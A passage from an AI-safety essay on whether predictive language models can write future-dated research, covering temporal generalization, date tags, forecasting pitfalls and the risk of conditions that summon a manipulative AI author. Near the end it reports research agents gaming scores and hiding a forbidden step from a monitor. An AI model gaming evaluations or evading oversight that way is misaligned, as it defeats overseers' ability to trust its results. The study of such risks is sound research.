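A model might also distinguish the past from the future by recognizing what appeared in its training data. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another, using made-up names so that earlier knowledge couldn't help. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more training passes over all the facts mixed together, it was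 still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the model's internal activity, names it had never seen were at the opposite end of a scale from those it had learned most recently.

This signal reflects when the model learned about an event, not when the event happened. If developers train a model on material about 1850 last, 1850 will look recent. The signal also can't separate the future from fiction, because a real event from 2028 and an invented one are both missing from the training data. It could help a model detect that something is outside its training data, but the model would still have to infer anything beyond that data from other evidence.

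### From the cutoff to the day of use

To estimate today's date, a model has to allow for the time since its training data ended, even if it knows exactly when that was. Developers need time to finish and test a model, and people then use it for months or years. Claude Fable 5.1, with its June 2026 cutoff, came out at the start of September, and Anthropic has promised not to retire it for at least a year. If people used it equally throughout those 12 months, four months of use would fall in 2026 and eight in 2027. Without a date in the prompt, the model's best guess for the current year would therefore be 2027.

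Use is unlikely to be spread so evenly, because people move to newer models. Anthropic's current list already includes Fable 5.2, which shifts the best guess of the date for Fable 5.1 back towards 2026. A model has no record of when its successor will appear, but it can learn from earlier models how long replacement usually takes.

The models in the Stanford tests didn't make this adjustment. OLMo2's training data run to December 2023, so nobody could have used the finished model before 2024. But after fine-tuning it always answered 2023, the most common year in its fine-tuning data. Answering 2024 or 2025 would have required reasoning about its own release.

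The post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* describes a stranger failure. GPT-4.1 answered yes to the title question, which doesn't give a year. It also answered that mammoths were still alive in December. A person would take "December" to mean the most recent one, but GPT-4.1 seems to have answered for whichever period fit the rest of the question. The post gives only a few examples, all from one model that had to answer in a single word. A model that can reason before answering might do much better, but neither test measures that.

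A date in the system prompt solves the problem only if the model accepts the date and uses it in what it writes. Gemini often did not accept the date it was given.

### How this affects a request

The effect of a lag depends on how the user specifies the date. If a model treats 2024 as the present and the user asks for a post "from five years from now", it will write one set in 2029. For a user in December 2026, that post would be only two or three years ahead of the real field instead of the intended five, which is safer but less useful.

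If the user specifies 2030, the same model has to predict six years of events instead of about four. With the 5% yearly chance of AI control from the earlier example, its estimated risk of AI control by 2030 rises from about 19% to just over 26%. This assumes that the model makes no use of training data about 2025 and 2026. In practice it will have been trained on some information about those years, and a user can reduce the error by describing recent events in the prompt.

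Stating today's date is simpler, but the Stanford results suggest that it may fix only part of the problem. When OLMo2-1B was told that the year was 2058, it could repeat that date if asked, but it still switched to the present or future tense at 2030. A post from such a model could be dated 2058 and still describe 2040 as the future. Hubinger and colleagues noticed a similar problem in GPT-3.5, which used "today" to mean the real present in texts set in the future.

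A misplaced tense is easy to correct and wouldn't matter much if the rest of the post fit the date in the prompt. A more serious error would be for the research ideas, available technology and likely authors to match the period of the training data instead. A post dated 2030 would then contain the ideas of 2023 or 2024, probably with a human author.

The tense test can't settle this, because it measures a choice between five common words. Models learn that choice from a huge number of sentences, so it may be unusually hard to change. A model could keep using the same tenses and still reason well about what researchers will know in 2030. Researchers could test this by putting different dates on the same unfinished document and checking whether the events, tools and authors in the continuation change with the stated year.

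## Can models be trained to predict text from later periods?

If a post dated 2030 contains only the ideas of 2024, developers may be able to fix this in training. Temporal generalization is how well a model trained on text from one period predicts text from a later one. To measure it, researchers train a model on text up to some date and compare its prediction error on text from before and after that date. They usually express the error as perplexity:

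perplexity = exp(average of −ln P(word))

A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

### How quickly predictions get worse

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two models on each of three collections of text. One model got only documents from before October 2017. The other, a control, got the same amount of text, but some of it came from 2018 and 2019. Both then predicted the same 24,000 new documents from those two years. Without the control, longer or harder documents in some months would look like a decline in the first model's performance.

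| Text | Perplexity of the control | Perplexity of the older model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.1 | 22.5 | 6% |
| A larger news collection | 18.4 | 21.3 | 16% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 21.4 | 23.1 | 8% |

The gap widened as the test documents got further from the end of training, but it was small on average because most of the words in an article would be the same in any year. For the first news collection, it was about 0.09 bits per word, out of roughly 4.5.

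Performance fell fastest on names and numbers, and faster in politics and sport than in lifestyle articles. The researchers also picked out 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. The older model predicted these words much better once they had already appeared in a document. Its perplexity on them was 110 overall, 695 on a word's first appearance, and 76 on its second if the first was still in the context window.

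A model 60% larger made fewer errors overall, but its predictions got worse at the same rate on later text. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) found something similar on a larger scale, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from 2013 to 2024 and models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. On months later than its training data, a model's perplexity was typically 16–18% higher than that of a same-sized model trained on all the months, and the gap was no smaller for the larger models. All these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so a much stronger one might have a smaller gap.

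How well a model predicts later text also depends on the subject. Models trained month by month had about 19% higher perplexity than the comparison model on documentation for future versions of PyTorch, a software library that changes quickly, and about 1% higher perplexity on answers to mathematics questions on the site Stack Exchange. Explanations of established mathematics, such as integration by parts, don't go out of date, so a model can predict them well without anticipating new theorems. A low error on later text is therefore weak evidence of foresight.

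### Training in time order

Hubinger and colleagues think developers can probably train models to generalize to the future, and they suggest two ways. The first is to present the training data in chronological order, so that the model has seen only the past and has to predict what comes next. A question about the near future would then be the same kind of task the model faced throughout training.

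They also give a reason to doubt that this would work, which is that continuous data train the model only on very short-range predictions, while data with large gaps provide very few predictions to train on. They suggest that developers could start with a model that reliably predicts a minute ahead and work up to longer intervals, but they consider it less likely that such a model would handle long horizons without further work. There is little historical data for training long-range prediction, since only five separate gaps as long as the one from 2026 to 2050 fit between 1900 and today. Each gap can be used only once, because the model has then been trained on the text that follows it.

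The experiments in *TiC-LM* provide a rough test of whether training in time order helps models predict later text. Li and colleagues trained one set of 3-billion-parameter models month by month and another from scratch on a mixture of all the months available at the time, using the same amount of text. On later months, perplexity was about 17.5% above the comparison model for the models trained month by month and 17.7% above it for those trained from scratch, so time order gave almost no advantage. It also made the models forget earlier text, as their perplexity on earlier months was 7% above the comparison model, while the models trained from scratch matched it.

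This differs somewhat from the experiment Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. Half of the month-by-month models' training text came from the first month, and none of the text had date labels. The researchers also retrained the second set only about every two years.

An experiment with invented biographies suggests why chronological order helps so little. *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) used biographies of at least 25,000 fictional people whose employers, cities and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. Small models were trained on the same dated records in either chronological or random order. The chronological models answered well about whichever period they had just read and poorly about the others. Repeating the whole sequence produced the same cycle of learning and forgetting. The models trained in random order could answer questions about every period.

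The explanation is that a model reading in time order hardly needs the date. Zhao and Zhu measure the value of knowing the year as

value of the year = lowest error without the year − lowest error with it

Suppose someone works for one company until 2012 and for another company for just as long afterwards. In a stretch of records from 2010 and 2011, the employer is always the first company, so knowing the year doesn't help predict it. If the records are shuffled, each company is the right answer half the time, and knowing the year provides one bit of information. In the chronological data, the measured benefit of knowing the year was close to zero. The models still processed the year, but it contributed little to their answers.

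Training in time order therefore rewards a model for staying current, which is easier than predicting the future. The chronological models also needed 27–58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact, so a developer could update a model often, and users would only need it to predict a short way ahead. But time order seems to teach the model to ignore date tags, which is a problem for anyone who wants to combine the two.

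Real text might teach a model more about time than these biographies did. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models keep a trace of the order in which they learned facts, and also trained models to report that order with 80% accuracy. They suggest that training on chronological data might reward a model for keeping track of what it read recently. But they studied fine-tuning, and leave open whether a model trained from scratch would keep the same trace.

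### Date tags

The second proposal is to attach the date and web address to every training document. A user could then ask for a document with the address of the Alignment Forum and a date in 2030, instead of typing a header that anybody could have written. Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested placing the tags at random points in the text, so that a user could ask for a tag in the middle of a passage and get the model's estimate of when the passage was written.

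Tags are only observations, so they can be false. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit publicly to using only genuine tags in training. Users could still put false tags in their prompts, as long as the model has learned to predict the training data rather than every stream of text that resembles it.

Honest tags could help a lot. In the earlier example of a 2030 header, a model that gave a one-in-a-million chance to its data running past 2030 was almost sure that the header was false. If careful labeling reduces false 2030 dates from one document in 100,000 to one in 100 million, the same calculation gives

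P(genuine | 2030 tag) = 0.000001 × 0.05 / (0.000001 × 0.05 + 0.00000001) ≈ 83%

This only makes the model treat the date as real. The model still has to predict what people will write in 2030, although it was never trained on a document with that tag.

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, tested this step directly. They trained models on news from 2010 to 2018 and tested them on news from 2019 and 2020. One model was trained on texts with a prefix such as "year: 2014", and another on the same texts without the prefix. They also trained nine models, one for each year, and tested the 2018 model on the later news. The models had to fill in missing names and dates.

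| Training | Perplexity, 2010–18 | Perplexity, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 11.7 | 14.4 |
| A separate model for each year | 13.6 | 23.3 |
| Year in front of each text | 11.3 | 13.6 |

The date prefix helped on both periods, and slightly more on the later one. On a separate set of questions about who held which job or played for which team, it raised the score for 2019 and 2020 from 19.8 to 22.2 out of 100. But no model predicted any of the facts that changed after training. The model with dates did better because it carried forward what was true in 2018, while the model without them often gave an answer that had been prominent earlier. For example, the model without dates answered that Janet Yellen chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2019, while the one with dates correctly answered Jerome Powell, who had taken over in 2018. Even this small advantage may partly come from exposure to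 text from the test period, because all the models started from one pre-trained on web text collected in April 2019.

The date prefix did teach the model something about how long facts last. As the researchers moved the year in a question from 2019 towards 2029, the model became less confident in its 2018 answers, and its confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before. It was also more uncertain about where a future basketball All-Star Game would take place than about where Seattle's Space Needle would be. This suggests that a model trained with date prefixes can learn that someone new will probably take over a job without learning who it will be. However, the test with places used only 86 hand-written questions, and after 2022 the model became less certain even about things that never move.

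Training with tags can make a model work less well for users who leave them out. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels in front of the text were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short passage. A model trained with date tags might similarly be worse at recognizing the period of an untagged paragraph.

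### Between known dates and beyond the last one

A model can interpolate, predicting text from a year between two it has seen, or extrapolate, predicting text from after the last year it has seen. Writing a post from 2030 requires extrapolation, but most of the successful experiments involve interpolation.

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, trained copies of a model on text from a single year and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. They call the difference a time vector:

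τ(year) = weights after training on that year − original weights

Vectors for neighboring years are similar, and mixing two of them produces a model suited to the years in between. On news, an equal mixture of the 2012 and 2016 vectors gave a perplexity of 13.77 on the intervening years, compared with 13.84 for the better of the two vectors alone and 13.65 for models trained on the year being tested. In identifying political affiliation, a similar mixture raised the score from about 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.83 for models trained on the year being tested.

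The method for future years uses text from the target year, so it isn't extrapolation. Suppose a developer has a news summarizer trained on examples from 2012 and wants one for 2016, but nobody has written example summaries for that year. The developer trains one language model on ordinary news from 2012 and another on ordinary news from 2016, subtracts the first from the second, and adds the difference to the summarizer. This works to some extent, but nobody can do it for 2030, because there is no news from 2030 to train on. Extrapolating would require extending the trend past the last year of data, for instance by adding the change from 2015 to 2016 to the 2016 model.

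*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) casts doubt on such a straight line. It found that a direction in embeddings, the lists of numbers models use to represent texts, could put speeches from between two known dates in chronological order. But earlier and later speeches did not continue along that direction when it was extended beyond those dates.

Some regularities carry over to later periods. Nylund and colleagues trained models on text from individual months and found that a model trained on one month also did relatively well on the same month in other years. It is therefore reasonable to expect text from December 2030 to resemble text from earlier Decembers. This helps a model predict the setting of a forum post, but not the ideas in it.

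Other designs stop a model from using later knowledge. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines separate models trained on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. Given a question with a date, the system excludes every model whose slice ends after that date and combines the rest. This reduced errors caused by later knowledge by up to 15%. The method makes answers about 2018 more faithful to that year, but for a question about 2030 it uses all the models.

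Of these experiments, only the one with date prefixes asked a model to write text dated later than any it had trained on. That model estimated its own uncertainty better but predicted none of the changes.

### Models that have read only old text

A model trained only on text from before 1914 allows a direct test, because we can compare its predictions with what was written later. Researchers have built many models with date cutoffs like this. Economists want to test trading strategies using models whose training data doesn't show which shares later went up. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several of these families, including ChronoGPT, which has one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. Historians want a model that writes as people did at the time, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) provides one for classical Chinese. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides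 a model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained on papers, patents and web text available by then. These models would suit a study of whether scientific text foreshadows later work, although they fill in missing words and don't write papers.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They then tested it and several similar models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured how improbable a description of each event, together with its year, was under each model. For the models trained on old text, the descriptions became more improbable from shortly before the training cutoff onwards and stayed that way. For the modern model Llama-3.1-8B, the improbability hardly changed across the centuries.

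In the second test, they asked each model what the event was and when it happened, and another model graded the answers. The table shows how often the models gave correct information beyond what was in the question, even if they got the year wrong.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |
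| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Luo and colleagues have good reason to treat the last column as a measure of leakage rather than foresight. They traced TypewriterLM's correct answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to library volumes with misleading dates. Both belonged to series that began before 1914, and the catalog listed each under the year its series started. Talkie-1930 correctly names the US president in 1936, which the researchers also attribute to leakage.

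These tests show that the models mostly lack information about the future, as their developers intended, but not how well the models can predict it. Testing whether a model recognizes an event measures memory, and even a brilliant forecaster in 1913 would not have recognized the name of a battle in 1942. The rise in surprise is a better starting point for measuring prediction, but part of it may come from unfamiliar vocabulary. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a modern common-sense test in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while a modern model's fell from 66% to 54%.

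A fairer test of foresight would compare real later events with invented ones of the same kind, described in the language of the time. *Lüshi-1840* mentions research on whether a 318-million-parameter model can tell real events from invented ones. A model that consistently assigned higher probabilities to real events after its cutoff than to invented ones would have some foresight, provided no later text had leaked into its training data. A 1913 model could be tested on events from 1937, which is as far ahead for it as 2050 is for a model trained through mid-2026.

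Current old-text models are probably too weak for a poor result to mean much. On a set of hard four-option school science questions, TypewriterLM got 28% right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Talkie-1930, the best of them, got 36%, compared with 52% for a modern model less than a third of its size. Luo and colleagues mention an "Einstein test", in which a model would have to reach Einstein's discoveries from what people knew before him. A model that struggles with school science would fail that test whether or not language models can in principle anticipate discoveries.

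### Forecasting an event and writing a document

The best evidence that language models can predict the future comes from asking them directly about events. In Lu's tests, for example, OpenAI's o3 did much better than guessing on Metaculus questions. Even results like this need careful interpretation, because researchers usually backtest rather than wait for the events. They ask a model about events that have already happened but that it supposedly hasn't read about.

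*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes how answers can leak, including through the choice of questions. For example, a researcher in 2025 might reuse a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The researcher needs questions whose answers are known, and a "yes" could not have been known before 2026. A model that detects it is taking a backtest can therefore infer that she died. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had this kind of flaw, as did at least 10% in another.

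Researchers also generate questions from old news reports, which tend to cover things that happened. One question in such a collection was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand without some reason to expect it. Simple classifiers could use shortcuts in the questions to correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that collection.

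Search tools can also leak later information. A search restricted to January through September 2024 returned a page that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Even pages that predate the cutoff can reveal later events, because the search engine ranks them using current knowledge. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently returned the Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. A model may also find human forecasts of the same event in its training data or search results, in which case it may match human forecasters only because it copied them.

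Rankings can reward gambling. Suppose every question in a test depends on one evenly balanced election. A forecaster who answers 50% throughout always gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who answers as if a particular candidate were certain to win gets a perfect 0 half the time and the worst possible score, 1, the other half. Gambling gives a worse score on average, but if enough people enter models that gamble, one of them will probably come top.

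Models trained on old text avoid some of these problems because they have no search tool and their release dates don't obscure what they were trained on. But the people who write the questions still know what happened.

Training a model to forecast runs into the same difficulty as training in time order. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that questions about events the model has already read about teach it to recall those events, a skill that doesn't transfer to predicting unknown outcomes. It suggests, among other things, training on events the model remembers poorly. Questions from a single period also reveal each other's answers, because a model that has just learned who won an election can guess who won the primaries. Sorting the questions by date fixes this, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out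 that it still doesn't reproduce the task of predicting further ahead.

Suppose all these problems were solved, and a model gave well-calibrated answers about events a year away, meaning, for example, that about 20% of the events it gives a 20% chance happen. This still wouldn't show that a paper it writes under the date 2050 contains real discoveries.

One reason is that a forecasting question comes with its possible answers, while a model writing a paper has to come up with the ideas. A model might give a 60% chance to the field of alignment settling on a method that nobody has proposed yet, and 20% to each of two existing ones. This could be an excellent forecast, but a paper about the new method would have to describe it, and the model may have no idea what it is. The new words in the news experiment are a small-scale example. The older model predicted them far better once the text had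 mentioned them, and a forecasting question usually mentions the new thing.

A sampled document also hides the model's uncertainty. If a user asks the model directly about the two existing methods, it can report 20% for each. If it writes papers from 2050 instead, one in five will describe the first method as the accepted solution, in the same confident prose as a real paper. The papers are calibrated as a set, but a user who reads only one can't tell that the model gives the paper's main claim only a 20% chance. The user would have to sample many papers and count how many describe each method as the solution to recover that figure from them.

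A model's accuracy one year ahead is also weak evidence of its accuracy 24 years ahead. Many one-year forecasts succeed because most things don't change in a year, as with the facts that the date-prefix model carried forward. Developers can check one-year forecasts and correct the model every year, but they can't check its predictions for 2050 until then.

A strong enough model might still put something true and new in the paper by reasoning its way to results that no human has found. The discovery would then come from the model's own research ability, and the date would matter only if it prompted the model to try harder. The user would have to judge the work on its merits. They could check a proof today, but a paper from 2050 would probably also report experiments, and the model would have to make up the results of any that nobody has run.

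## Which conditions should one choose, if any?

Suppose a research group has a plan that might solve part of the alignment problem. The group can carry out the plan, or it can ask a predictor for the papers that would exist if the plan had worked, and copy them. Let n again be the prior probability of no manipulative AI, and c the plan's chance of working without one. By Lucassen and Hubinger's comparison, the group should use the predictor when

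nc / (nc + 1 − n) > c

As before, this holds whenever c is below 2 − 1/n, which is about 0.89 if n is 0.9. Predicting can do better because the condition excludes every world in which the plan failed, whereas a group that acts could end up in one of those worlds.

Trading the risk of running out of time for the risk of a manipulated answer helps only up to a point. Suppose the group has a 60% chance of running out of time and faces no other risk, so it succeeds 40% of the time. If using predictions cuts that risk to 30% but adds an independent 30% risk of a manipulated answer, the group succeeds 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Trading away more than half of the original risk at the same one-for-one rate would lower the success rate again.

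### A plan with two steps

Lucassen and Hubinger also consider a plan with an easy step that works 90% of the time and a hard step that works 10% of the time. The group can predict both steps, carry out both, or mix the two approaches. Their formulas give these chances of success.

| What the group does | n = 0.9 | n = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts both steps in one run | 45% | 8% |
| Predicts each step in a separate run | 42% | 4% |
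| Carries out the easy step, predicts the hard one | 43% | 8% |
| Predicts the easy step, carries out the hard one | 9% | 5% |
| Carries out both steps | 9% | 9% |

At n = 0.9, nearly all the benefit comes from predicting the hard step. Predicting the easy step as well is slightly better than carrying it out, because adding a 90% event to the condition makes the condition only a little less likely, while carrying out the step has a 10% chance of failure. Lucassen and Hubinger find it strange that asking for a whole solution is better than asking for only the part one can't do. At n = 0.5, a manipulative AI is so likely from the start that acting is best by a small margin.

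As before, one run is better than two when the chances of the two steps add up to more than 2 − 1/n. Here they add up to 1, so one run is always better. If each step instead had a 10% chance and n were 0.9, one run would succeed 8% of the time and two runs 22%.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts every answer from a world without a manipulative AI as a success. Lucassen and Hubinger justify this by imagining a condition such as a published solution that several trusted researchers approve with high confidence. But the user can only condition on the approval, and researchers sometimes approve wrong solutions.

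Suppose the two-step plan leads to a correct, approved solution 9% of the time, as before, and to an approved solution with an undiscovered flaw another 9% of the time. At n = 0.9, an approved solution from the predictor is correct 31% of the time, contains an honest mistake 31% of the time and comes from a manipulative AI 38% of the time. The group is still more likely to get a correct solution by using the predictor than by acting. However, a group that acts finds out in 82% of cases that it has no approved solution and can keep working, while a group that uses the predictor always gets an approved solution, which is wrong 69% of the time.

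Harder problems make this worse. If a correct solution had a 0.1% chance and a flawed one still had 9%, fewer than one in 200 of the predictor's approved solutions would be correct.

The two-step formulas also assume that the steps succeed or fail independently. If success in the first makes success in the second more likely, a single run looks better than it does in the table. The rule ignores the added risk from AIs that people build later in the predicted world. It also assumes that a manipulative AI always fakes the condition, which probably overstates the risk. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the comparison. Prediction is most useful when a plan is unlikely to work, a manipulative AI is very unlikely to exist, and people can recognize a correct answer.

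### Choosing a condition

For groups that decide to use a predictor, Lucassen and Hubinger advise thinking about specific mechanisms when estimating whether a plan would work, but then writing a prompt that conditions on the broadest sufficient event. If any long interruption to chipmaking would be enough, the prompt shouldn't specify an earthquake in a particular month. Narrower events are less likely, and in the earlier example with a 0.1% prior, going from a 1% event to a 0.1% event raised the risk from 9% to 50%.

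This advice matters less when an AI couldn't foresee the extra detail. A condition can also be too broad. "AI doesn't take over" is true even in all the ruined worlds johnswentworth described. Prompts consist of documents, which tend to be specific. For example, a news report about idle chip factories has to say what stopped them. Lucassen and Hubinger wonder whether developers could train a model to accept statements from an "omniscient narrator", so that a user could state a fact about the world without inventing documents that imply it.

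Hubinger and colleagues add that the user should never ask for more ability than the model has. Suppose people produce a competent paper on some topic one time in ten and a breakthrough one time in 10,000, while a manipulative AI, with a prior probability of 0.1%, would produce either half the time. The chance that the AI wrote the paper is then 0.5% if the user asks for a competent paper and 83% if the user asks for a breakthrough. If the model can only write a competent paper, asking for a breakthrough increases the risk without improving the paper.

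They suggest finding the right level by listing conditions from likely to unlikely, measuring how well the model does under each, and stopping when the results no longer improve. This works if the model's ability limits the results. But if a very capable model starts predicting an AI author halfway down the list, the papers it generates may keep getting better, so the user would see no reason to stop.

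It would be safer to go through the list using problems that people have solved since the model's training data ended, because nobody would have to act on the answers and graders could check them against known results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) recommends such problems for testing research agents.

A decision transformer would offer finer control. It predicts the score a text will get before writing it, so a user can request a particular score. This also makes it easy to request a score far above any in the training data, and Hubinger and colleagues consider decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary models if used carelessly.

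Another suggestion is to start with a smaller question. Jermyn would ask predicted researchers what they wish they had worked on, and Hubinger and colleagues consider asking how to condition a predictor safely. People are more likely to make progress on safe conditioning than to solve alignment, so a human is a more plausible author of the answer.

The user still has to trust the first answer, though, and perhaps nobody knows a safe method. In that case, a developer that had used up its lead over competitors building the predictor would have wasted that lead. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want people to work on the question now, which would also raise the probability that the model assigns to a future human answer.

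### Asking the model for its odds

All these rules need an estimate of the probability that the predictor, not the user, assigns to the condition. If the condition is a future event, the user can ask the predictor for this probability. For example, if a model gives a 5% chance of a chip export ban by 2028, the user can enter that number in the formula and check the model's record on similar questions whose answers are now known.

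Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be much harder for a counterfactual present. A model trained on data showing that there was no worldwide pause in 2024 will put the chance of one close to zero. The user needs an estimate that ignores some of that data, and the estimate depends on how much is ignored. The chance of a pause might be one in 1,000 using data up to the start of 2024 and perhaps one in 50 using data up to 2015, and no later event can show which figure is right.

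Reading the probability directly from the model's output doesn't solve the problem either. The exact wording of any long news report is extremely improbable, so the report's probability depends far more on its wording than on how likely the pause is. Even for future events, a stated probability may differ from the one the model uses to generate the text. In Lu's forecasting tests, models gave worse forecasts in a script than in a direct answer.

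The user also needs the model's prior for a manipulative AI. Lucassen and Hubinger leave open whether anyone can test this safely.

### Unseen worlds and careless users

Even with a well-chosen condition, the user sees only a text, not the world that the model inferred. Asking for more documents from the same world doesn't help much, because an AI in control could fake those too. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labeling AI-written text in the training data, so that the user could ask the model which label a new text would have. This might expose an AI author, but not an AI that had persuaded a human to write the text.

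The quality of the answer is no safeguard either, because a manipulative AI would try to write exactly what an expert reviewer hopes to read.

A group that chooses its conditions carefully can also still be harmed by groups that don't. Hubinger and colleagues expect competitors to copy the leading developer's successful training method, because training is expensive and departing from a proven method is risky. But trying a new prompt costs almost nothing, so competitors have little reason to copy the leader's cautious conditions.

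Even people inside the careful group might misuse the model. An employee might ask about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or look up share prices for the year they plan to retire. Others might deliberately ask for weapon designs from a world where a global war had prevented advanced AI.

Small risks add up quickly over many requests. Suppose users send 10,000 careless requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of returning a manipulative AI's work. If those chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one request does so within a year. People already send models careless questions about the future, but this danger begins only when models can imitate such an AI well enough to do harm. After that, a slow and careful research program may finish too late. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the leading developer would have to use its predictor quickly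 to reduce the overall danger, while keeping its own staff from using it carelessly. They consider this one of the largest difficulties with their approach.

### Directing agents instead

In 2026, AI developers have another way to get alignment research from models. They give a post-trained agent a task, some tools and a measure of success. In September, for example, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" for menial tasks (Cawley, 2026, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*).

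In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe such a system in detail. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For each problem, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for ways to train the behavior out of a small model.

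Each agent started from a briefing that listed the benchmarks and rules but included no test questions. Before every attempt, it wrote a short paper explaining its method, and a monitor checked the code against the paper and the rules. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the small model, and a separate program scored the result. The score was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. Another benchmark, hidden from the agents, tested whether the improvement was real.

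On all ten problems, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods that the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150.

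In a further test, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the agent closed 65% of that version's safety gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The test covered only the same ten problems.

For a problem that people can test today, it seems best to use no condition. An agent can run the experiment instead of guessing what researchers would have found at another date or in another world, and the result counts no matter who had the idea.

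People still choose what to test. Chen and colleagues found that starting an agent from a human idea didn't improve its results, but humans had already picked the problems and benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that humans are still very important for coming up with ideas.

Chen and colleagues chose problems with measurable outcomes. They contrast these with tasks such as finding information that is in a model but missing from its answers, as in the diamond and camera example. Agents can't yet use a benchmark to check whether they have succeeded at this kind of task, and a user might want a textbook from 2050 for it.

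### Which hazards carry over?

Some hazards of prediction disappear only if post-training turns a predictor into something else. Hubinger and colleagues consider the possibility that it doesn't, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape the model's replies, merely adds another condition. They cite a mathematical result for training that rewards good replies but penalizes the model for moving away from its original predictions. In the ideal case,

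new probability of a text ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The exponential plays the part of a likelihood. With β = 1, a text whose reward is 2.3 points higher becomes ten times more probable relative to the other.

If real training comes close to this, an assistant is still a predictor, conditioned on something nobody wrote down. Several conditions could earn the same reward, since both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" fit good ratings. If training instead produces an agent with its own aims, careful conditions won't make it safe. Hubinger and colleagues thought the first possibility plausible but uncertain, and the coin-flip test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that assistants are at least not pure predictors.

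| Hazard | Predictor | Directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| An unlikely request points to a manipulative AI | Yes | Only if the agent is still a predictor underneath |
| A later date brings in later AIs | Yes | No, since the work happens now |
| A forecast makes itself come true | Possibly | Only if the agent makes forecasts, but it can also act on the world directly |
| The model treats its own guesses as evidence | Yes | Yes, though real experiments correct some of them |
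| The model mistakes the date or suspects a test | It may predict the wrong world | It may misjudge what is new, or behave differently |
| The work is convincing but wrong | Yes | Yes |
| The model has aims of its own | Ruled out by assumption | Possible |

Chen and colleagues' study provides some evidence on the last two rows. Their monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. The researchers excluded these runs, but the monitoring may have missed others. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current agents are not good enough at detecting such tricks in research.

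Bowkis and colleagues argue that convincing but wrong work would be a serious problem even if agents never tried to deceive anyone. Developers train agents on human approval, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the first clear sign of an error could be a dangerous model that has already been released.

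Their other concern is how people combine many results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is secretly working against its developers, and that ten papers each report that it is safe. A paper would report this 90% of the time for a safe model and 30% of the time for a dangerous one. If the papers are independent, the probability of danger falls to about two in a million. If all ten depend on one shared assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, it falls only to 3.6%. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share assumptions, and so are the researchers in ten papers sampled from a single predictor.
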